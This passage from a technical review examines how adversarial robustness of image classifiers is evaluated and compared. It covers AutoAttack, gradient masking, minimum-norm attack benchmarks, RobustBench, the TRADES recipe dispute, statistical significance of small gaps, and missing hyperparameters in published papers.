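| K-winners-take-all, 0.031 | 52.4% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |

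On the first three models, targeted APGD alone came within 0.02 percentage points of the full AutoAttack result. On the last, FAB found no adversarial examples, so its 79.28% is the clean accuracy. Square Attack, which needs no gradients, lowered accuracy the most. AutoAttack's 18.50% still seems too high for this defence. Pintor and colleagues averaged the gradient over 2,000 noisy copies of each image and got 9%, although on only 100 images.

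In *Less Is More?*, Melis, Scionis and colleagues (2025) measured what each attack in AutoAttack contributes by adding the attacks one at a time, on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images at an epsilon of 8/255. A query is one forward or backward pass through the model.

| Attacks run | WRN-28-10, images broken | PreActResNet-18 | Vision transformer | Sparse ResNet-18 with masked gradients | Queries per image, WRN-28-10 |
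|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 28.6% | 38.8% | 40.0% | 65.6% | 196 |
| And targeted APGD | 32.2% | 41.4% | 41.9% | 76.7% | 1,440 |
| And FAB | 32.2% | 41.4% | 42.0% | 76.7% | 3,290 |
| And Square | 32.2% | 41.4% | 42.0% | 86.3% | 6,683 |

On the three ordinary robust models, the last two attacks use more than three quarters of the queries and break at most one more image in a thousand. Melis and colleagues conclude that the extra computation isn't justified for models without masked gradients. Skipping these attacks works for comparing many similar models during development, but it is risky for a final score because a tester would use Square Attack to detect masked gradients. In Melis and colleagues' tests, random starts typically made a difference of 0.1 points or less.

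### What an AutoAttack score must still state

The 2020 AutoAttack paper describes two configurations of the attack. The introduction gives five restarts for each of the three gradient-based attacks, while the section that defines the ensemble gives a single run for the cross-entropy attack and nine target classes for the other two. The introduction also mentions AutoAttack+, which needs more computation and lowered the reported accuracy in one more case than the basic version did.

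The tester still chooses the norm, epsilon and number of test images. Croce and Hein used whole test sets except on ImageNet, where they used 1,000 images. With 100 images, the standard error near 50% accuracy is about 5 percentage points, which is small enough to show that a defence's accuracy fell from 48% to 0% but far too large to judge a gap of one point.

Randomised defences need a different procedure. If the model adds noise to each prediction, a single gradient may point the wrong way, and an image that fools the model once may not fool it again. Croce and Hein average 20 gradients at every APGD step, drop FAB, shorten Square Attack to 1,000 iterations and report the mean of five runs. On each of nine such models, AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than the one reported, in one case 9.92% instead of 47.6%. Testers who report a score for a randomised defence have to state how many gradients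 the attack averaged and how many runs they made.

Other defences process the image before the network receives it, or adapt themselves at test time. Pintor and colleagues tested one that compresses each image as a JPEG, a step without a usable derivative. They first attacked the network without the compression and passed the altered images to the full defence. Accuracy was 51% with one APGD loss and 70% with the other. An attack that approximated the missing derivative reduced it to about 1%. AutoAttack is also poorly suited to this kind of transfer because, when it fails on the network without compression, it returns the original image, even though the altered one might have fooled the full defence. Its code now prints warnings about randomness and zero gradients, but users still have to change the attack themselves.

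### Accuracy at every epsilon

AutoAttack gives one accuracy at one epsilon. A minimum-norm attack instead looks for the smallest change dᵢ that fools the model on each image, and one run then gives a whole robustness curve:

$$\rho(\epsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[d_i > \epsilon\big]$$

The curve of accuracy against epsilon starts at the clean accuracy and falls as epsilon grows. Each point is an upper bound on robust accuracy, since a better attack might find a smaller change that causes a misclassification.

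The curve helps distinguish a robust model from a failed attack. Every model's accuracy should fall to zero at a large enough epsilon, so a curve that flattens out above zero means that the attack is failing. The curve also shows whether a model that leads at 8/255 still leads at 4/255 or 12/255.

### AttackBench

Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) used such curves to compare attacks in *AttackBench*. They ran 102 implementations of 20 attacks on five CIFAR-10 models, and a smaller selection on four ImageNet models. They used default settings and allowed at most 2,000 queries per image. They searched over epsilon to turn the fixed-epsilon attacks into minimum-norm ones.

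For each image they took the smallest change that any attack had found, which gives the lowest known curve. If A is the area under one attack's curve, A\* the area under the lowest curve and ε₀ the epsilon at which the lowest curve reaches zero, the attack's optimality is

$$\xi = \frac{\rho(0)\,\epsilon_0 - A}{\rho(0)\,\epsilon_0 - A^{*}}$$

If the lowest curve covers half of the box with height ρ(0) and width ε₀, and another attack's curve covers 60%, that attack's optimality is the ratio of the uncovered areas, 0.4/0.5, or 80%. An attack that always finds the smallest known change scores 100%.

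Under the ℓ∞ norm on CIFAR-10, the targeted and untargeted versions of APGD were the best attacks, at 97.6% and 97.5%. FGSM reached 62.9%. No attack reached 100% under any norm, which supports combining several attacks.

An attack's score could depend heavily on whose code ran it. Under the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes, APGD scored 90.9% with its original code and about 26% with the version in ART, a popular library. Cinà and colleagues traced the gap to ART's default of five restarts instead of one, which used up the 2,000 allowed queries before the attack had tried the smaller epsilons. With no cap on queries, the gap would presumably shrink. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) repeats the fall from 90.9% to 26% in a short summary without saying that it applies to ℓ1. Under ℓ∞, the norm most readers would assume, ART's version scored 77.5%.

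On ImageNet under ℓ∞, the original APGD code performed badly (39.1%) and another library's version performed well (97%). Cinà and colleagues point out that the original maximizes cross-entropy loss by default, while the other version maximizes DLR loss. This difference can't fully explain the gap, since the two versions performed about equally on CIFAR-10. A description of an APGD attack is incomplete without the library and the loss.

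### Tuning the attack to the model

AutoAttack uses the same settings on every model. *HO-FMN* (Mura, Floris and colleagues, 2024) instead tuned an attack for each model. It started from FMN, a minimum-norm attack that shrinks its current epsilon when the altered image fools the model and enlarges it otherwise. It combined three losses with four ways of choosing the steps, for 12 configurations. For each configuration, it tried 32 groups of settings, eight spread evenly over the range and 24 chosen using a statistical model of the results so far. The tuning images were separate from the 1,000 test images.

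On nine CIFAR-10 and three ImageNet models, the best tuned attack lowered accuracy by 1.9 to 3.9 points more than default FMN did. DLR was the most successful loss. The tuned attack also beat the better of two APGD runs on 10 of the 12 models, by 0.1 to 1.4 points.

That last comparison favors the method on CIFAR-10, because Mura and colleagues report three tuned configurations per model against two versions of APGD. The configuration that ranked first in tuning wins on four of the nine models, ties on one and loses on four. They also left out the full AutoAttack because they considered it unfair to compare four attacks with one, but its results would still be useful to a reader who wants the lowest upper bound on robust accuracy.

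Tuning one configuration took about 263 seconds, compared with 7.5 seconds for a single attack on the same batch of 128 images. Once tuned, the attack produced a full curve in about five seconds, while APGD took about 15 seconds to reach a similar result by searching over epsilon.

### Minimum-norm ensembles

Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, combined minimum-norm attacks into ensembles with a fixed total number of queries. They started from seven attacks, with optional restarts and target classes, and repeatedly gave more queries to whichever improved average optimality most per query. They built the ensembles on 17 models and tested them on 13 others, using 1,000 images per model and totals of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image.

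The table counts the held-out models on which the 12,000-query ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack.

| Norm | Whole curve | Usual epsilon only | Average difference at the usual epsilon |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower than AutoAttack |
| ℓ2 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| ℓ∞ | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher |

For the most common CIFAR-10 and ImageNet threat models, AutoAttack is still slightly stronger at the usual epsilon, where it used at most about 6,700 queries per image. The whole-curve comparison somewhat favours the ensembles, because Scionis and colleagues measured optimality against the best results from the same pool of attacks they used to build the ensembles, and they reconstructed AutoAttack's curve by drawing straight lines between its results at ten epsilons. The pool contains only gradient-based attacks, so they caution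 that it can't fairly test models with masked gradients.

Their results on rankings are more useful for someone reading published scores. When they ranked the 20 CIFAR-10 models with AutoAttack at ten ℓ2 epsilons, 17 moved by at least five places. Some movement is inevitable because a ranking at a tiny epsilon is nearly a ranking by clean accuracy. But models also change places at epsilons above the usual value of 0.5. At 0.5, a model trained against ℓ∞ attacks leads one trained against three norms together by 71.1% to 58.9%. At larger epsilons the second model overtakes it, and the areas under their curves are almost equal.

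To rank models without choosing an epsilon, Scionis and colleagues divide the area under each model's curve by the area for a hypothetical model that resists attacks on each image as well as the best model in the group. This index still involves a choice, because it gives very large changes as much weight as small ones. Under ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10, the model with the highest index (87.7%) ranks third at 8/255, where it trails the two leaders by 1.3 points, or 13 images. The full curve lets readers decide which sizes of change matter to them, and those who care about changes too small to notice have good reason to prefer the score at 8/255.

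Scionis and colleagues also propose a way to save computation. More queries can only lower a curve, so they reject a new model if its curve after 4,000 queries lies entirely below an established model's curve after 12,000. The rule correctly predicts the result of the full 12,000-query comparison, but it doesn't prove that the new model is less robust, because the established model's curve is also only an upper bound on its robustness. In their example the gap is so wide (an index of about 46% against 88%) that a reversal is very unlikely, but for two models a point apart, the result would depend on how well the attacks work on each.

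## Telling a better method from a better recipe

Papers that propose a training method usually support it with a table in which the new method has the highest robust accuracy. A higher score shows that the new method is better than another only if both used the same recipe or were tuned equally carefully, the evaluation attack was strong against both models, and the gap is larger than chance would produce.

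Let R(M, r) be the true robust accuracy that method M reaches on average with recipe r. Let g be the amount by which the evaluation attack overstates a model's robustness, and e the chance error in one score. The gap between two reported scores is then

$$S_B - S_A = \underbrace{R(B,r_B)-R(A,r_B)}_{\text{method}} + \underbrace{R(A,r_B)-R(A,r_A)}_{\text{recipe}} + \underbrace{g_B-g_A}_{\text{attack}} + \underbrace{e_B-e_A}_{\text{chance}}$$

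Only the "method" term measures the effect of the method. The "recipe" term is what A would have gained by switching to B's recipe, and it is zero when the recipes match. The "attack" term can determine a ranking by itself, as it did for the models with masked gradients.

### The TRADES dispute

In 2019, Zhang and colleagues reported 56.6% robust accuracy for TRADES under a 20-step PGD attack. Mądry and colleagues had published 45.8% for standard adversarial training, also with 20 attack steps, and researchers generally attributed the gain of about 11 points to the new loss.

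Rice and colleagues then reached 57.7% with standard training by keeping its best checkpoint, which they chose on the test images. They used the attack from the TRADES paper and what they describe as the same network. They also retrained TRADES, which reached 55.9% under that attack. They concluded that early stopping could match the gains of virtually all recent improvements on standard training.

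Pang and colleagues pointed out that the TRADES code also stops early, so early stopping can explain how standard training matched TRADES but not why it surpassed it. They found that the two programs used different settings, notably a weight decay of 2 × 10⁻⁴ for TRADES and 5 × 10⁻⁴ for Rice and colleagues. They then trained models with each loss under several combinations of settings. The table pairs their runs at ε = 8/255 so that only the loss differs within a row.

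| Network | Weight decay | Batch normalization | Standard, AutoAttack | TRADES, AutoAttack | TRADES lead | Change in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | Train | 48.51% | 48.96% | 0.45 | −2.29 |
| ResNet-18 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | Eval | 48.75% | 49.06% | 0.31 | −2.03 |
| WRN-34-10 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | Train | 48.72% | 50.94% | 2.22 | −1.64 |
| WRN-34-10 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | Train | 52.19% | 53.83% | 1.64 | −2.03 |
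| WRN-34-10 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | Eval | 51.93% | 53.80% | 1.87 | −1.90 |
| WRN-34-20 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | Train | 49.03% | 51.18% | 2.15 | −2.23 |
| WRN-34-20 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | Train | 53.26% | 54.22% | 0.96 | −1.10 |
| WRN-34-20 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | Eval | 53.14% | 54.39% | 1.25 | −1.19 |

TRADES is more robust in all eight pairs, but an unmatched comparison can reverse the result. On WRN-34-10 in train mode, standard training with the higher weight decay (52.19%) beats TRADES with the lower one (50.94%) by 1.25 points. In the equation above, the method effect is 2.22 points in favour of TRADES and the recipe effect is 3.47 points against it.

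TRADES also has lower clean accuracy in every pair, by 1.1 to 2.3 points, so someone who cares about both measures could reasonably prefer either loss.

Raising the weight decay improved TRADES by 2.0 to 2.9 points on WRN-34-10 and by 3.0 to 3.8 points on WRN-34-20. Pang and colleagues put the gain at about 4 points in their text, which fits only the largest of these. At an epsilon of 0.031, five retrained WRN-34-10 models averaged 54.28%, only 1.2 points above the 53.08% of the model that the TRADES team released.

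The gain looks larger within their experiments because their retraining at the original weight decay reached only 51.85%, below the released model. That lower score may be due to their schedule, which first cuts the learning rate 25 epochs later than the TRADES code does. The delay gives the early overfitting seen with low weight decay more time to develop, so it probably exaggerates the benefit of raising weight decay.

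The retrained TRADES model ranked first on AutoAttack among CIFAR-10 models trained without extra data. That comparison has the same flaw, now in TRADES's favor, because only its recipe had been retuned. Friendly adversarial training, for example, scored 53.51% with a weight decay of 2 × 10⁻⁴.

Gowal and colleagues compared TRADES with standard adversarial training on WRN-28-10, using the same weight decay, schedule, early stopping rule and attacks. TRADES had higher robust accuracy, at 51.91% to 50.80% on CIFAR-10 alone and 59.45% to 58.41% with 500,000 extra images. They present this as evidence against the claim that standard adversarial training does equally well.

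| | Rice and colleagues | Pang and colleagues | Gowal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Same, by their account | Same within each pair | Same |
| Weight decay | 5 × 10⁻⁴ for standard, 2 × 10⁻⁴ for TRADES | Same within each pair | 5 × 10⁻⁴ for both |
| Checkpoint | Early for both, chosen on test images for standard | Best PGD-10 accuracy | Best PGD-40 accuracy on validation images |
| Evaluation attack | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack | AutoAttack and a further targeted attack |
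| More robust loss | Standard, by 1.1 points | TRADES, by 0.3 to 2.2 points | TRADES, by 1.1 points |

The two comparisons with equal weight decay and stronger attacks gave similar results. On wide networks with these recipes, TRADES raises robust accuracy by one or two points and lowers clean accuracy by a similar amount. Most of the 11-point gap reported in 2019 came from the recipe, since standard adversarial training later closed it without changing its loss function.

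Tuning may still explain some of the difference between methods, because Gowal and colleagues brought standard adversarial training to 51.81% robust accuracy, almost level with TRADES at 8/255, by raising only its training epsilon.

### How large a gap has to be

The ten standard runs of Gowal and colleagues had a standard deviation of 0.23 points. If two methods both vary this much and each has n runs, the difference between their means has a standard error of

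$$\mathrm{SE} = 0.23\,\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

By the usual 5% test, an observed gap counts as more than chance if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. The true gap has to be about 2.8 standard errors for an experiment to have an 80% chance of passing that test.

| Runs per method | Standard error | Smallest observed gap that passes | True gap detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.64 | 0.91 |
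| 3 | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.29 |

With one run per method, an experiment can reliably detect a gap of about 0.9 points, and with five runs, a gap of about 0.4. Detecting a gap of 0.34 points, the average difference between TRADES models at the two common epsilons, takes eight runs per method, and detecting 0.1 points takes more than 80.

The TRADES lead of 1.11 points passes easily. It is the difference between the better of two TRADES runs and the mean of ten standard runs. Picking the better run could add up to 0.13 points, but subtracting that still leaves a lead of about four standard errors.

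These thresholds depend on a standard deviation estimated from only ten runs. Its 95% confidence interval is about 0.16 to 0.42 points, so the threshold for single runs could be anywhere between 0.44 and 1.16 points. The standard deviation also differs between methods. For five TRADES runs, Pang and colleagues measured 0.10 points at one epsilon and 0.24 at the other, and results from single-step methods near a collapse can vary by tens of points. A team that runs each method five times and estimates the variation from those runs alone needs an observed gap of about 0.34 points instead of 0.29.

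More seeds show whether a lead would survive retraining, but every run still faces the same 10,000 test images. A lead might come from those particular images and shrink on new ones. To estimate this error, count the images on which two models disagree, meaning that one model withstands the attack and the other doesn't. If the models are equally robust, each disagreement is like a coin toss, and with D disagreements among N images the gap has a standard deviation of

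$$\frac{\sqrt{D}}{N}$$

Suppose exactly one of the two models is correct on 1,000 of the 10,000 images. The standard deviation of the lead is then about 32 images, or 0.32 points. A lead of 1.11 points is 111 images, or 3.5 standard deviations, which chance would produce about once in 2,000 comparisons. Anyone who has both models can replace the assumed 1,000 with the real count.

The model from Rice and colleagues had a smaller lead over the released TRADES model in the AutoAttack ranking, 53.42% to 53.08%. Under the same assumption, that 34-image difference is about one standard deviation, so the result is less certain. The comparison was also unequal, because Pang and colleagues list the leading model as WRN-34-20 and the TRADES model as WRN-34-10, which is half as wide.

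Seed variation and test-set error overlap when each method has a single run. Two equally good networks from different seeds will fail on different images, and 1,000 such disagreements would give the gap between them a standard deviation of 0.32 points, close to the 0.33 implied by the seed experiment. Much of the variation between seeds may therefore come from which test images each network misses, so adding the two errors in full would count this part twice. With many runs per method, the seed variation averages out, leaving only the error from the choice of test images.

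### Reporting the best of several runs

These calculations assume that a reported score comes from a typical run. If a team trains k models and reports the highest test score, that score is too high by c_k standard deviations on average, where c_k is the expected maximum of k draws from a standard normal distribution.

| Runs to choose from | c_k | Average gain at a standard deviation of 0.23 |
|---|---|---|
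| 2 | 0.56 | 0.13 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.27 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.35 points |
| 25 | 1.97 | 0.45 points |

Choosing a run on a validation set gives a smaller gain. If the validation and reported scores have correlation ρ across runs, the average gain is about ρ times the figure in the table. When the choice is made this way, the test score is a fair estimate for the chosen model, but comparing that model with one ordinary run of another method is still unfair.

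*Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (Johnson and Rim, 2026) replaces the training attack with a penalty computed from the network's weights and its pattern of active units. Johnson and Rim trained on MNIST from 25 random initializations and kept the model with the best validation accuracy, rather than the best test or robust accuracy. Clean accuracy on MNIST is so close to 100% that it may be a poor guide to which model is more robust, and the bias from this selection is therefore probably well below two standard deviations. They describe no such selection for the PGD-trained models in the comparison.

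The selection matters most for the paper's claim that the method matches PGD training against small changes to an image. The paper limits the ℓ2 norm of each change to a fraction ε of the image's ℓ2 norm.

| ε, relative to image length | No adversarial training | New method | 3-step PGD training | 40-step PGD training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 99.17% | 99.27% | 99.19% | 99.20% |
| 0.020 | 98.63% | 98.97% | 98.96% | 99.02% |
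| 0.050 | 95.47% | 97.50% | 97.93% | 98.10% |
| 0.150 | 17.54% | 60.33% | 72.53% | 76.03% |

At an epsilon of 0.010, the new method leads 40-step training by seven test images, but an undefended network is only three images behind 40-step training. Because the test barely separates defended from undefended networks at that setting, it can't show that the two defences are equally good. The tie at 0.020 is stronger evidence, because the undefended network is clearly behind there. Johnson and Rim say the small margins need replication across seeds. The large deficit at 0.150 is more certain, because choosing the best of 25 models could only have made it smaller.

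The extra runs also affect the claim about speed. One epoch takes 12.7 seconds with the new method and 110.5 seconds with 40-step PGD training, so the new method is 8.7 times as fast when each is run once. But if it needs 25 runs to reach its reported accuracy and PGD training needs only one, it takes about 318 seconds per epoch in total, nearly three times as long as PGD training.

### What RobustBench controls

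The public ranking RobustBench was a response to unreliable evaluations. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues report in *RobustBench* that in 2021 each list had a fixed norm and epsilon, for example 8/255 under ℓ∞ for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. The maintainers ran AutoAttack themselves instead of accepting submitted scores.

They excluded three kinds of model that standard attacks can't test reliably: those whose gradients are generally zero, those with random components, and those that solve an optimization problem for each prediction. They also invited other researchers to submit stronger attacks. If Square Attack lowered accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks had finished, the code flagged the score as possibly too high. The K-winners-take-all defence triggered this flag, and running Square Attack with 30 restarts reduced its accuracy from 18.50% to 7.40%.

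These rules deal with the attack term in the equation. Each team chose its own recipe and network size, whether to use extra data, and how many models to train before picking one to submit. The ranking listed each network's architecture and marked entries that used extra data, and users could search for models with the same architecture. Croce and colleagues warn that such factors strongly influence performance and that comparisons of techniques must account for them.

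The ranking is therefore more useful for choosing a robust model to download than for learning which idea made it robust. In 2020, for instance, Gowal and colleagues beat the best earlier CIFAR-10 score obtained without extra data by 3.46 points, but they combined TRADES, weight averaging, SiLU and a much larger network. At equal network size they still gained 3.12 points, so size explains little of the lead. Finding how much each of the other changes contributed takes experiments like the ones in their paper, because a ranking doesn't separate them.

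### The FastAT Benchmark

In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) kept the training recipe, as well as the evaluation, the same across methods. They reimplemented 19 fast adversarial training methods, most of them single-step, and compared them with PGD training in the same code. They used no extra data and trained every method with three seeds.

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Network | ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, PreActResNet-18 for Tiny ImageNet |
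| Optimizer | SGD, initial learning rate 0.1, momentum 0.9 |
| Schedule and length | One-cycle, 100 epochs |
| Batch size and weight decay | 128 and 5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Label smoothing | 0.4 |
| Weight averaging | τ = 0.9995 |
| Checkpoint | Best PGD-10 accuracy on 1,000 held-out images (2,000 for Tiny ImageNet) |

The paper does not state its epsilon, so readers have to look for it in the released code. The next table gives some of the methods' accuracy under AutoAttack and their ranks among 21 entries on the CIFAR datasets and 20 on Tiny ImageNet. LIET removes label information to prevent catastrophic overfitting, FGSM-PGI starts each attack from earlier gradients, NuAT penalizes inconsistent predictions on similar images, and ELLE encourages the loss to be locally linear.

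| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.49% (1st) | 26.90% (1st) | 19.77% (2nd) |
| NuAT | 50.10% (2nd) | 14.41% (21st) | 10.20% (20th) |
| LIET | 49.99% (3rd) | 26.64% (2nd) | 19.88% (1st) |
| FGSM-PGI | 49.89% (4th) | 26.29% (3rd) | 19.55% (3rd) |
| PGD without weight averaging | 44.33% (17th) | 21.44% (15th) | 17.04% (13th) |
| ELLE | 32.46% (21st) | 21.21% (17th) | 18.81% (7th) |

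Pan and Yao say that the rankings are broadly the same across datasets. LIET, FGSM-PGI and PGD with weight averaging do stay in the top four on every dataset, but NuAT falls from second to last. ELLE's low rank on CIFAR-10 probably comes from one failed seed. Its standard deviation there is 25.27 points, which would fit two runs at about 47% and one near 3%.

The ranking of methods also depends on the attack used to evaluate them. On CIFAR-10, PGD training with weight averaging ranks first under AutoAttack but seventh under PGD-10, where it scores 55.05% to LIET's 56.69%. Pan and Yao don't compare their rankings with those in the original papers, so their benchmark doesn't show how many published leads disappear when every method uses the same recipe.

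Even in this benchmark, the recipe differs in one respect. According to the description, every method uses weight averaging, but the results include PGD training both with and without it. On CIFAR-10, 15 of the 19 fast methods beat PGD training without averaging, but none beats it with averaging. The paper's claim that good single-step methods can match or surpass PGD training therefore depends heavily on which version is the baseline. The only fast method to beat the averaged version on any dataset is LIET, which leads by 0.11 points on Tiny ImageNet, about one standard error with three runs each. LIET's speed advantage is more convincing, since it trained on CIFAR-10 in 2,605 seconds, against 7,027 for PGD training.

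### A shared recipe or an equal tuning budget

Using the same recipe for every method removes differences in recipe from the comparison, but the measured gap between methods still depends on which recipe they share. If method A works best with a weight decay of 2 × 10⁻⁴ and method B with 5 × 10⁻⁴, the choice of a common value could decide which one performs better. A recipe developed for one method may also favour close relatives of that method.

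The FastAT results are open to this objection. Pan co-wrote the papers that introduced LIET and the FGSM-UAP family, which do well in the benchmark, and a recipe close to the one used to develop these methods would unintentionally help them. NuAT's collapse on CIFAR-100 could likewise be due to a weakness of the method or to a penalty that needs a different strength on that dataset.

The alternative is to tune each method separately and give every method the same budget:

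1. Fix the threat model, the data, the network and the range of values to search for each setting.
2. Try the same number of configurations for each method and choose the best one on validation images.
3. Retrain each chosen configuration with new seeds.
4. Test those models once with a strong attack and report all the runs.

New seeds matter because the best configuration in a search wins partly by luck, and luck raises the best score more for a method whose scores vary more. If two methods each had 20 configurations, all with the same true accuracy, picking the best score would inflate the result by about 0.37 points more for the method with a standard deviation of 0.4 points than for the one with 0.2.

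An equal budget isn't completely neutral either. TRADES has β to tune in addition to the usual settings, so 20 trials cover its options less thoroughly than those of the standard loss. It also matters whether the budget is measured in trials or computing time. At the speeds Pan and Yao measured on CIFAR-10, 20 runs of PGD training with weight averaging take about 39 hours, enough for about 54 runs of LIET. Equal computing time makes sense if the claim is that a method gives the most robustness for a given amount of computing time, and equal trials if the claim is about the best accuracy each method can reach.

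Pang and colleagues recommend tuning the settings more carefully on validation sets or following a long-tested setup. They also warn that ranking old methods by their released models can underestimate good ideas that came with poor settings. A full search for every method often takes too much compute, but comparing methods under a few shared recipes can show whether a conclusion depends on the recipe. The eight matched pairs for TRADES vary weight decay, batch normalization mode and network size. TRADES leads in all eight, by 0.31 to 2.22 points, which is better evidence for its loss than a larger lead under a single recipe would be.

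## What papers leave unspecified, and what fuller reporting would let a reader check

Anyone who wants to compare an older method under a shared recipe first has to find its original training settings. In 2020, Pang and colleagues did this for 21 methods tested on CIFAR-10, taking some settings from the papers and retrieving others by hand from the code.

### The settings of 21 methods

| Setting | Values, with the number of methods using each |
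|---|---|
| Initial learning rate | 0.01 (3), 0.05 (1), 0.1 (14), 0.2 (1), 0.3 (1), rising from 0 to 0.2 (1) |
| Epochs | 30, 64, 76, 80 (1 each), 100 (2), 105, 110 (1 each), 120 (3), 128 (1), 200 (8), 300 (1) |
| Batch size | 32 (1), 50 (2), 60 (1), 128 (11), 200 (1), 256 (5) |
| Weight decay | 1 × 10⁻⁴ (4), 2 × 10⁻⁴ (9), 5 × 10⁻⁴ (8) |
| Early stopping of training | Yes (2), no (19) |
| Early stopping of the attack | Yes (2), no (19) |
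| Learning rate warm-up | Yes (2), no (19) |
| Epsilon warm-up | Yes (2), no (19) |

The initial learning rate varies by a factor of 30 and the number of epochs by a factor of 10. If every epoch covers all 50,000 training images, the number of weight updates ranges from about 11,700 (30 epochs with batches of 128) to 200,000 (200 epochs with batches of 50). Only the original adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, "free" adversarial training, and a 2020 method called adversarial vertex mixup have the same settings in every row. The other 18 methods each have a unique combination.

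Pang and colleagues don't say which settings came from papers and which from code. At least the TRADES entry came from code, since they list the 76 epochs in its code instead of the 100 in its paper. They link to code for 18 of the 21 methods, so a reader checking an entry for the other three would have to start from the paper.

Their table has no columns for the number of attack steps, the step size, the starting noise or the batch normalization mode. They compare the last two for TRADES and for the code of Rice and colleagues, but for most of the other methods, a reader would have to go back to the code to find these settings.

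### Gaps that a later team had to fill

Rice and colleagues found information missing twice in their study of robust overfitting. In one case, the training logs for the released ℓ∞ ImageNet model were missing, and the model's checkpoint file indicated only that training had included at least one epoch at a learning rate of 0.001.

Missing ℓ2 settings may have changed one result. Rice and colleagues trained TRADES on CIFAR-10 under an ℓ2 limit of 128/255, but neither the TRADES paper nor its code gave ℓ2 settings for that dataset, so they used the attack that had worked for standard adversarial training. The best TRADES checkpoint had a robust error of 53.6%, compared with 28.4% for standard adversarial training.

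The two losses differ by only a point or two under ℓ∞, so a 25-point gap under ℓ2 is suspicious. TRADES might do badly under ℓ2, or the borrowed settings might not suit it. Rice and colleagues tested whether robust overfitting occurs with TRADES under ℓ2, and the rise in error to 58.2% by the end of training suggests that it does. A reader who used the same numbers to compare the two losses would have to guess about the missing settings.

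### How much papers leave out

The broadest count of missing details covers machine learning in general. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (Liu, Pei and colleagues, 2026) checked the text of 23 papers from the 2024 ICML conference against 8,921 requirements for reproducing them, which experts had drawn up for the PaperBench benchmark. The papers fully specified 45.4% of the requirements. Missing hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate and weight decay) made up 26.2% of the gaps.

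That is roughly 55 hyperparameter gaps per paper, although one missing value may affect several requirements. The count also excludes released code, which may supply many of the missing values.

Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *RECLAIM*, found a similar problem with computing time. They needed to know how much computation it would take to reproduce each of 100 papers from the 2025 NeurIPS conference, but only 20 gave the figure directly. They also cite Edward Raff's attempt, published in 2019, to reproduce 255 papers without using their authors' code, which succeeded for 162 (64%). Some failures had causes other than missing settings, so the success rate doesn't measure how complete the papers were.

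### Why reports are incomplete

None of these studies asked authors why they left a setting out. Several habits that could lead to omissions are well documented, but the claim that they do is mostly inference.

Researchers sometimes treat their code as the full specification. For example, the 2026 FastAT Benchmark of Pan and Yao does not state its epsilon and leaves it to the released code. They may have omitted it because the code was public, but this is a guess.

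Teams also inherit settings from earlier repositories. Pang and colleagues think that a weight decay of 2 × 10⁻⁴ became common through Mądry and colleagues, and the code for adversarial vertex mixup supports this. Its repository has the same name as Mądry and colleagues' repository, cifar10_challenge, and its settings match theirs on every row of the table above. Inherited settings may go unreported because a team that edits an existing program keeps every value it doesn't change, and may never have a reason to look those values up.

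Library defaults can make even a stated setting wrong. Pan and Yao give an initial learning rate of 0.1, a momentum of 0.9 and a scheduler called OneCycleLR. PyTorch's scheduler of that name takes a peak learning rate and by default starts at one twenty-fifth of it. If 0.1 is the peak, training starts at 0.004, and if 0.1 is the starting rate, the peak is 2.5. The first reading is much more likely, since 2.5 would be extreme. Unless the code turns this off, the scheduler also overrides the reported momentum of 0.9 and varies it between 0.95 and 0.85 during training.

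Page limits can explain why settings are hard to find, but not why they are missing altogether. NeurIPS allows nine pages of main text in 2026 but sets no limit on technical appendices, and Wang and Liu, for instance, put their experimental setup in an appendix. However, the conference tells authors to think of the appendix as "optional reading" for reviewers, which gives authors little reason to make it complete.

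Some papers omit how much a result depends on a setting such as weight decay because measuring this requires a sweep, while reporting the value used does not. The NeurIPS instructions allow this reason. Their example of a justified "No" is a paper that omits error bars because they would require too much computation.

Finally, authors may leave out settings they think don't matter. Pang and colleagues judged that the settings they studied were "mostly overlooked" in other papers. This is plausible for weight decay, which barely affects clean accuracy.

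### What checklists ask for

NeurIPS introduced a reproducibility checklist for submissions in 2019, along with a code policy and a reproducibility challenge, as Pineau and colleagues describe. In 2026, the conference rejects papers without review if they omit the checklist. Authors answer each question with "Yes", "No" or "N/A" and add a justification of one or two sentences.

Question 4 asks whether the paper discloses "all the information needed to reproduce the main experimental results", whether or not the authors provide code. Question 5 asks whether the data and code are openly available, with instructions that include the exact command and software environment. Authors may answer "no" to question 5, and the conference can't reject a paper just for lacking code unless the code is central to its contribution.

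Question 4 sets the right standard, but authors have to judge what information a reader needs. An author who thinks the batch normalization mode is irrelevant can honestly answer "Yes" without reporting it. More specific questions would help, such as those in ACL's 2021 *Reproducibility Checklist* for language research, which cover the exact number of training and evaluation runs, the range searched for each hyperparameter, and the validation score corresponding to each test score. A reader who knows the number of runs can estimate how much choosing the best one may have raised the result.

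Reports also need to cover the baselines. The 2022 NeurIPS guidelines included both the new method and the baselines in the main results for which authors should provide code and instructions.

### A reporting table for adversarial training

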